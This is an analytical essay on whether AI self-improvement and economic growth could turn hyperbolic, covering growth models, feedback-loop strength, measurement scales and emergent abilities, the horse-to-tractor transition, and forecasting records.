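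In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single process to world output since 10,000 BCE. In this model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets larger, and random shocks push it up or down. The shocks have lasting effects because a good century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster. The model therefore gives a range of dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady growth since 1950 suggests. Growth since about 1970 had also been slower than the model predicted.

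An observer would be much more likely to see a transition coming under Roodman's account than under Hanson's. In Roodman's, the growth rate should rise slowly for a long time beforehand, with some noise. In Hanson's, it stays flat within each mode, so Kelly's argument holds and the past growth rate gives no warning. Once a new mode began, however, an economy that doubled every three months would be hard to overlook.

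The historical data cannot settle whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of steps. Steps that get shorter and steeper resemble a hyperbola when plotted over a long enough period, and Hanson's model has only two completed transitions as evidence. Most figures before 1800 are reconstructions with large errors, and researchers often fill the gaps between them by assuming smooth growth, which hides steps. Yakovenko's population curve has some features of both patterns, since it accelerates within each period and also changes abruptly around 1700. The slowdown of the last half-century fits Roodman's model poorly. Hanson's model can accommodate it more easily because a growth mode may last a while before the next begins, but this flexibility also makes the model harder to refute.

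### What could make AI progress hyperbolic

Von Foerster proposed that more people make the population grow faster per head. The AI version replaces people with software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, who then improve the software further.

Whether this speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times that software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Capability here means how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of hardware. If S is capability and R is cumulative effort, then S is proportional to R^r. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The amount of research done each month is then proportional to S, which gives

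dR/dt = cS, and therefore dS/dt is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r).

The exponent is 1 when r = 1, which makes growth exponential. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Speed of research, relative to the last doubling | Time taken by the first four doublings | Long-run result |
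|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 months | Growth continues but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months | Infinity after 41 months |

In all three cases, improvements get harder to find. Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 40% more research than the one before, but by then the software can do research twice as fast. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the supply of research.

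The simple model omits several factors. People still do part of the research, so doubling software capability less than doubles research effort, and the loop is weaker than r alone implies. Experiments also need computing power, and a million capable programs sharing the same chips may not achieve much. Meanwhile, the stock of chips is growing, which speeds up progress independently of the loop. An observer who saw AI progress accelerate would have to separate these effects before attributing the acceleration to self-improvement. The value of r can also change, and could fall from above 1 today to below 1 once researchers had found the easier improvements.

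### How short can each round get?

With r = 2, the tenth doubling would take 16 days and the twentieth would take 12 hours. The equation allows this because it treats improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, and people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new version before it can work on the next.

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. Suppose that a round always takes six months and each new system is the square of the last, on some scale: 10, then 100, then 10,000,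 then 100 million. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability remains finite at every date.

A true singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of two years, one year, six months, three months and so on add up to four years. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough, because its sum grows without limit. The gains in each generation can be modest, and may even shrink, as long as their sum has no limit. Ord shows that both conditions are necessary and that together they are sufficient, so larger gains per generation can't make up for generations that take too long.

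The demographers who brought up pregnancy in the 1960s made a version of this point. Human generations can't become arbitrarily short, and training runs probably can't either. Some loops can take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the program that manages its work. But that program is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips can take decades.

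Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one occurs, to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. If the limit were one doubling every three months, capability would grow sixteenfold a year. That growth is finite, but people might well be unable to follow it, which is what "technological singularity" ordinarily means. Even a tenfold speed-up of research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress each year.

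This makes a rising growth rate harder to interpret. If monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, both the growth rate and the level stay finite on every future date, even though the early figures look like the approach to a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the formula. They can still count as evidence, and he suggests that AI companies report their generation times, since a shrinking generation time would be more informative than a steep curve.

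The choice of measure can also produce an infinity that means very little. Suppose engineers measure reliability by the average time between mistakes. As a system approaches perfection, that time goes to infinity, while the share of correct answers only rises to 100%. Ord makes the same point about an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind tested at any length, but it could still be poor at things the test leaves out, such as learning from a few examples.

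### Is the loop strong enough?

According to the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026), the best current data imply that the AI self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. On the simplest reading, a self-sustaining loop turns each gain into another gain of the same size. At a fifth to a tenth of that strength, an improvement of 10 points leads to one or two more, and the total levels off at about 11 to 12.5 points. AI would be helping to improve AI, as Naam accepts it already does, but each round would add less than the one before.

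Smith (2026) summarises the reasons behind the estimate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and each advance in AI speeds up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and Naam saw no sign that progress had accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November. They accepted that progress had accelerated but found that each unit of it cost more than the last, and estimated that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

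The table of r values shows that rising effort per improvement does not settle the question by itself. Naam's number is more useful because he compares the loop with the level it needs to reach. It is also more vulnerable to error, since it combines several uncertain quantities and a mistake in any of them affects the result. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, called the case cogent but dependent on many assumptions, and remained agnostic.

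The most direct challenge to Naam's claim about acceleration came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated that the company had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Smith adds that the report relies on the company's internal capability measure, so outsiders must take much of it on trust.

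METR's estimate and Naam's could both be correct. METR compared the pace of research with and without AI's help, while Naam estimated how much more the next improvement will help. A company can double its research speed once by giving every researcher a capable assistant and still have a feedback loop that fades out. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would need to find that each advance in AI sped up research enough to produce the next advance at least as quickly, without a growing supply of chips and money.

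The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the loop will soon become much stronger. In a few years, AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous open problems, and he thinks AI research resembles mathematics in important ways because researchers can check many results automatically and persistence helps. He expects that once AI matches the best human researchers, thousands of copies working at many times human speed will make progress radically faster. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers readers who doubted this and still expects superintelligence by 2030.

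None of these replies corrects Naam's calculation. Patel questions whether a figure based on today's systems will still apply to systems that can do the whole job. The argument has some force, because a loop with a slow human step can look weak until AI takes over that step. But mathematical proofs are quicker to check than training methods, which may need an expensive experiment on thousands of chips. If that remains so, AI research will speed up less than research in mathematics did.

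### Why fitted dates move

In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen tried to derive the date of the singularity directly from AI data. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but Pedersen is frank about where the date comes from. Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the intervals between major releases; the share of code that AI writes; and the number of research papers that describe AI abilities as "emergent". Pedersen fitted each series with a hyperbola of the form k/(T − t) + c, where the constant c shifts the curve up or down.

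When all five series had to share one date, the best-fitting date was always the latest one the program could try. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is almost a straight line over the period measured, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen then looked for series that fitted best with a nearer date. Only the count of papers did, and its best date was a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the shared date moved back to the latest one allowed. When a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because the scores had never contributed to it.

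Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about machines doesn't follow from the data. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so no hyperbola could have fitted them for long, and the series on AI's share of code had only two points. Pedersen also fitted the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth, which most people wouldn't call a constant rate.

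The result for the papers is also weak, because Pedersen's method compares a hyperbola only with a straight line. The count of papers may be growing hyperbolically, but the method cannot rule out exponential growth. An exponential also bends upwards, so a hyperbola will fit it better than a line will, and the fit will produce a date. For example, if a quantity doubles every two years for ever, a hyperbola of Pedersen's form can match its level, slope and curvature exactly at any moment, and that hyperbola reaches infinity 5.8 years later.

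Fits to better data have a related problem, because a change in the date can be offset by a change in the exponent. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000, assuming in turn that the population would become infinite in 2030, 2040 and 2050. According to Yakovenko, the exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to the simple hyperbola that the scatter in the data could explain the differences. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers try this, and suggests that a doomsday around 2100 with a suitable exponent also fits reasonably well. Yakovenko suggests plotting 1/x, which falls in a straight line if growth is a simple hyperbola and bends away from zero when growth stops following that curve. The population data leave the line after 2000.

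Repeating the fit as new data arrive is a better test than a single good fit. If growth is truly hyperbolic, the predicted date stays fixed as it gets closer. In the exponential example above, next year's fit will again put the date 5.8 years away, so the date moves a year later every year, like the mirage in Kelly's essay. For world population, von Foerster's date was 2026. Four decades later, Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used population and economic data together and obtained 2052, give or take ten years. Differences in method account for some of that shift, but a date that moves so far is an unreliable prediction. Anyone can check Pedersen's Tuesday the same way by counting the papers again next year and repeating the fit.

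## Can steady progress have sudden effects?

Machine ability has no natural unit, unlike population, where four billion people are twice as many as two billion. Anyone who plots machine ability must first choose a scale, and that choice can determine whether the line looks straight, bends upwards or levels off.

### One chess program on three scales

Ed Felten encountered this problem with chess in a series of posts on the Princeton CITP blog. Elo ratings predict chess results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. For more than thirty years from the 1980s, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line while their computing power grew exponentially. Felten thought machine design might show the same diminishing returns. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then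 intelligence will reach roughly T log T after time T. That is only slightly faster than linear growth and much slower than Good's intelligence explosion.

Readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential progress. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the arithmetic. Exponentiating every Elo rating produces a second rating system, which Felten called ExpElo. ExpElo predicts exactly the same results, but uses the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference, and on that scale chess programs improved exponentially. The same method works on any rising series, because exponentiating turns a linear trend into an exponential one and taking logarithms reverses the change.

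The table shows a program that gains 50 Elo points a year, Felten's figure for the historical average, against an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Elo rating compared with the opponent's | Points won for each point the opponent wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −500 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 5 | −250 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | +250 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 20 | +500 | 17.8 | 95% |

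As the rating rises in a straight line, the ratio of points grows exponentially, by a factor of 4.2 every five years, and the expected score follows an S-curve. Percentage scores on AI tests tend to follow an S-curve too, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A model that keeps improving at the same pace will therefore seem to take off and then stall.

Felten preferred Elo because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide, which is a convention for human players. One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that chess results can only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably true of chess, but thought error rates were a natural measure for tasks such as image recognition, which Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* discusses. Even error rates leave a choice of scale, as Ord's example of the time between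 mistakes shows.

### Did the models jump, or did the marking?

Felten's chess programs improved smoothly, but some abilities of language models seemed to arrive all at once. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If they were right, a steady increase in size was producing sudden effects in the models themselves.

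A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed such jumps to the way answers were scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. It gets a five-digit answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. If only perfect answers get credit, the score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an even sharper case, in which a score that rises smoothly with model size becomes a jump from 0 to 1 once a pass mark is set. It calls this the mechanism behind many apparent jumps.

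Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having the GPT-3 family of models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance under the strict marking. They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases came from two ways of marking, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave full credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

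Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found discontinuities in tasks such as modular arithmetic and transcription into the phonetic alphabet, even under the gentler marking.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On eight of twelve test sets, results improved from the start. On the other four, all hard exams or mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the probability that the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same loss, so all-or-nothing marking could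 not explain the change. From there, performance rose gradually rather than jumping.

The clearest evidence of real leaps comes from training the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested whether they could add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had largely failed, and these groups remained distinct when error was measured on a continuous scale. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size, as most do, could see a sudden breakthrough when the chance of success had risen only slightly.

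In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models through training and saw the probability of the correct answer jump between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, the model had learned which earlier words to consult, such as the place where a phrase had occurred before. Pasting those learned patterns into the copy saved just before the jump gave it most of the missing ability. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and larger ones learned the skills earlier and more reliably.

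The choice of metric therefore explains some of the apparent jumps but not all of them. Strict marking is also sometimes appropriate. An accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct, so the jump from 17% to 95% is real for the accountant, even though the model's accuracy on single digits improved smoothly.

### How a capability index is built

AI models tend to max out a test within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI, so no single test can chart many years of progress. Epoch therefore combines many tests, 41 in one version, into a capability index. The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare candidates who had answered different questions.

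*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each test has two, its difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model needs to have taken every test. If models A and B took an easy exam, and B and C took a hard one, B's two results help the computer estimate how much harder the second exam is. The computer can then place A and C on the same scale.

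The formula also determines how large a gain in capability each rise in score represents. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units higher scores 88%, and a model four units higher scores 98%. Under this method, a rise from 50% to 88% is therefore the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 98%.

Epoch AI set the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch says that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress on the index was therefore exponential progress in time horizon, just as steady progress in Elo was exponential in ExpElo.

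### Does AI ability have a good vertical axis?

A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither chart shows how fast AI is improving. A sprinter twice as fast as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, but nobody can say what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would be like. General ability is like football in that people can often agree that one model is better than another but have no way to measure by how much.

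The index has the same problem, because the size of its steps depends on the assumed S-curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, redraw the curves to match, and predict the same test scores. The essay notes that Epoch's researchers tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. They had also been puzzled that their method made the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggested that the data on older models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable. The essay instead argues that the gaps depend on the modelling assumptions, so nobody should expect them to match how impressive a model feels.

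Time horizon has real units, but treating them as units of ability has an odd consequence. If the time horizon doubles every six months, then at any point the last seven months brought a larger gain than all the years before them combined.

In Epoch's defence, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a model can raise its index score only by doing well on several tests that are hard for other models. So if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show a straight line. This is a reason to prefer the index, but it doesn't establish that progress is linear.

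The best reply draws on points that the essay concedes. People can compare some gaps as well as levels. The United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, and most people would agree without needing a unit of democracy. Similarly, ability is surely closer to a straight-line function of the index than of the index raised to the 250th power. Early thermometers had a similar defect, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists gradually corrected it as theory and instruments improved. The essay still holds that statements about acceleration need a scale that is almost exactly right.

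That standard is too strict for one kind of acceleration. Let C be the index and let y = g(C) be any smooth rescaling of it that always rises with C. By the chain rule,

dy/dt = g′(C) × dC/dt.

If progress on the index suddenly doubles in speed, g′(C) is the same just before and just after, so progress on the new scale doubles in speed at the same moment. Changing the scale can therefore remove a gradual speed-up but not an abrupt one. However, the scale itself may have a kink if harder tests that separate models more finely replace the old ones at about the same date, a possibility the essay raises for the recent index results.

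### Overtaking

Changing the scale on which two players are rated doesn't change which one is ahead, as long as higher scores stay higher. If a program's rating passes a champion's in May, it also does so in May on the ExpElo scale, or on any other such scale applied to both players. Overtaking is therefore a threshold whose date doesn't depend on the choice of units, provided that both sides face the same task and people have agreed on what counts as doing it well.

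How sudden the change feels depends on how long the contest stays close. With a rating difference of d points, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so

d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)).

An expected score of 10% means that the program is 382 points behind, and 90% means that it is 382 points ahead. Gaining the 763 points in between takes 15.3 years at 50 points a year. Even at equality, when the expected score rises fastest, it rises by only about seven percentage points a year, so anyone who kept the results would have had plenty of warning.

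In the 2025 essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, used chess to argue that steady progress leads to sudden equivalence. Jones wrote that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% of them ten years later. Jones also gave the computers' rate of improvement as 50 rating points a year, but at that rate the reversal should have taken about 15 years. The starting date of 2000 is also too late, because IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

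But Jones has a point about winner-take-all contests. Suppose that the program and its opponent play matches of 100 games, with no draws, and only the match result matters. Luck largely cancels out over 100 games, so the program needs a lead of only 45 rating points for a 90% chance of winning the match. Its chance goes from 10% to 90% in less than two years. Kasparov won a six-game match against Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch by 3½ to 2½ fifteen months later. IBM had upgraded the machine in the meantime, but a drop of only 1½ points in Kasparov's score was enough to reverse the result.

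### When human help stops adding anything

Chess players were still useful after losing to a machine. In 1998 Kasparov helped launch a form of chess in which players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to grandmasters, programs and teams combining the two. In a similar event in 2014, according to Kelly's book *The Inevitable*, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42.

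This suggests a later threshold, the date at which a team of human and machine is no longer better than the machine alone. Identifying it doesn't require a unit of ability either, since an observer only has to compare results with and without the human. In chess, this threshold came many years after the first. If the 2014 result is a fair guide, people could still contribute something 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. By then, a gain of 50 points a year would have put the machines some 850 points further ahead. The comparison is rough because the entrants did not all use the same hardware.

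thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, describes how it ended: people working with machines still won for a brief period, and "then the humans no longer added anything." It is hard to put a date on this. The best programs now make so few mistakes that strong opponents with computer help mostly draw, and a draw gives no clue to whether the human contributed. Felten had estimated in 2018 that the best programs were only 100 to 200 points short of perfect play, a ceiling that nobody can pass on any scale. Near such a ceiling, the human contribution can shrink to nothing without any event to mark it.

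The same test would work for other jobs. thezvi argues that doctors may already make diagnoses worse when they overrule an AI system. To find out, a hospital would have to compare the system's diagnoses with and without a doctor's corrections on the same cases, and repeat the comparison as the system and the doctors changed.

### Jones's horses

The main example in Jones's essay is the horse. Steam engines appeared around 1700 and, by Jones's account, improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

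The figure for engines is reasonable as an average. Growth of 20% a decade for 200 years multiplies efficiency by 38, and the best steam engines of 1900 turned roughly 38 times as much of their coal's energy into work as the first ones had. The long wait was also real, and the number of horses grew during it. The census counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 24 million on farms in 1910, roughly one for every four Americans in both years. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations.

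The collapse was slower than Jones describes. The table gives rounded figures from the census and the US Department of Agriculture.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million | about 1,000 |
| 1920 | 25 million | 0.2 million |
| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

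The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. It fell by almost 90% over the four decades from 1920 to 1960. That is still fast compared with the two centuries of engine building that came before, but a farmer could have started work before the decline began and retired before it ended.

Cars, lorries and tractors with internal combustion engines replaced horses, while steam engines were too heavy for most farm work, so no single steadily improving machine caused the change. When a tractor became cheaper than a team of horses depended on the prices of fuel, feed and labour as well as on the engine, so a chart of engine efficiency would not have shown it. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri have argued that farmers had good reasons to adopt tractors slowly, since early models were poor and farm wages stayed low until the 1940s. On their account, tractors became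 the cheaper choice at different times on different farms.

Jones's last example comes from Anthropic, where in 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. In December the company's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, these staff were getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. The change took only months because colleagues could switch by typing the question into a different window. They didn't have to buy new equipment or wait for the old to wear out, as farmers did when they replaced horses with tractors. The change affected only one task, and Jones remained employed.

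### Many crossings in one economy

An economy contains thousands of tasks, and machines will overtake people at different tasks at different times. If each task passes from people to machines within a year, but these changes are spread evenly over forty years, people in each trade see their work disappear suddenly, while the share of all tasks done by machines rises by a steady 2.5 percentage points a year. Felten similarly observed that computing became about ten billion times more powerful over several decades, while its effect on society and the economy was gradual.

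The overall change would be abrupt if many of the dates fell close together. That is more likely with AI than with engines, because one new model can take on translation, programming and bookkeeping at once, whereas engineers had to design tractors and lorries separately. Law, habit and the need for physical equipment would still spread the dates out. The horse population shows both effects, since a single kind of engine caused the whole decline, but the decline took forty years.

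Steady automation can speed up a project suddenly when its tasks depend on one another rather than simply adding up. Suppose a research project needs 100 hours of human work, done one step after another, and each month AI takes over one more hour of that work and finishes it in negligible time. The project goes twice as fast after 50 months, ten times as fast after 90, and a hundred times as fast after 99. The share of the work that AI does rises in a straight line, but the speed follows 100/(100 − n), where n is the number of months. This is a hyperbola of the kind that von Foerster fitted to population. If five of the hours cannot be automated, the speed levels off in month 95 at twenty times the original.

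## Do past forecasts show how fast things have changed?

People who disagree about how to measure machine ability can still ask whether an ability arrived sooner than they expected. Altman does this informally in a 2025 essay, where he compares how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the years in between felt. He infers from this that living through the coming changes will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

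The argument has two steps. The first is a judgement that AI changed so much in five years that a forecast of the changes would have sounded absurd, yet people coped. The second is a projection that the next period will feel much like the last.

### Will the next stretch feel like the last?

Even on a smooth exponential curve, the projection depends on whether people respond to relative or absolute change. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, so it grew from 1 to 32 between 2020 and 2025 and will reach 1,024 in 2030. If people respond to relative change, the two periods should feel the same, because the measure grows 32-fold in each, but if they respond to absolute change, the second should feel larger, because the measure grows by 992 units rather than 31. Altman also expects the rate of progress to keep rising, which would make even the relative change larger in the second period.

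thezvi, the online name of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objected that the calm so far is beside the point. Being close to building superintelligence does not make the world look strange, but building it would. If the explosion has not arrived, its absence is no evidence about how it will feel. Suppose that one theory predicts a gentle singularity and another a violent one, and that both predict quiet years beforehand. Quiet years then give nobody a reason to prefer either theory.

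The objection is weaker against Altman's view that the singularity is gradual and has already started, because the years since 2020 would then be a sample of it. But that is what the two writers disagree about, so the calm of those years cannot settle their dispute.

thezvi also questioned the standard of comparison. Altman's essay offers the reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. People did all of that in 1000 BCE. Anyone who judged change by these things would have missed the Industrial Revolution. And people cannot adapt to everything, because some changes would kill them or leave them unable to compete for what they need to live.

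The essay closes by using the same comparison for a different purpose, to make OpenAI's predictions about 2030 easier to believe. Altman writes that a description of the present would probably have sounded crazier in 2020 than those predictions sound now. But one crazy-sounding forecast that came true is little evidence for the next one unless somebody also counts those that failed, which requires a written list of such forecasts.

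### What memory does to old expectations

The first step of Altman's argument relies on people being able to work out what they would have thought in 2020. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested something close to this in *I Knew It Would Happen*. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, they asked students at two Israeli universities how likely various outcomes were. For each trip, the students gave a probability between 0 and 100% to fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once.

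Between two weeks and several months later, the students unexpectedly received the same list in a different order. They were told to repeat their earlier probabilities or, if they had forgotten them, to give the ones they would have given on the eve of the trip. Then they marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Among students whose errors leaned one way or the other, 67% did this after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance.

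This made the past seem less surprising than it had been. As far as the students knew, 16% of the events they had originally given a 5% chance happened. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who forget their surprises will not learn to expect more of them.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and knowing about it does not seem to help. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes experiments in which people read a short account of a historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, with four possible endings. People told which ending was supposedly real rated it about twice as likely, on average, as those who were not told. The results changed little when the psychologists asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending. The psychologists also briefed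 one group on the bias and told them to correct for it, but that group still showed it.

If the same thing happens with technology, a person who in 2020 gave a 10% chance to fluent chatbots by 2025 may now remember having given 20%. Altman's 2020 forecast would then have sounded even crazier at the time than his readers now imagine, which supports the first half of his first step. The bias may also help explain why the years felt manageable, since people would remember half expecting what happened. Getting used to new technology is a separate effect. None of these experiments covered a gap of five years or a whole field of technology, so the size of the distortion is a guess.

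A written forecast records both the probability and the event, and the event matters just as much here. Altman's phrase is "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and two people can agree on everything AI did by 2025 but disagree about whether that happened. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, concludes that people have to write down their predictions in advance. It quotes a later warning from Fischhoff that people who underestimate past surprises subject their beliefs to "inordinately weak tests".

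### A tournament and the size of its surprises

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be decided, out of 172.

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further off. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance.

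Information theory offers a way to measure such a miss. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and it happens, the surprise in bits is

surprise = log₂(1/p).

An event with a probability of 50% carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. Each further bit halves the probability, so five bits is as surprising as five heads in a row. The table applies this measure to the olympiad and to three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In each case, the event is AI doing as well as it did.

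| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise | Experts' probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

The two groups' olympiad forecasts were only about six percentage points apart, but the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely, a difference of nearly two bits of surprise. Hindsight bias can also be measured in bits. If knowing the outcome doubles the probability people think it had, as in the experiments the CIA describes, the outcome seems exactly one bit less surprising.

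The same improvements in language models lay behind several of these results, so a forecaster who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the others. Adding up the superforecasters' column, which gives odds of one in 30,000, therefore overstates how unlikely the results were. A single large surprise is also unremarkable in a long list. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen.

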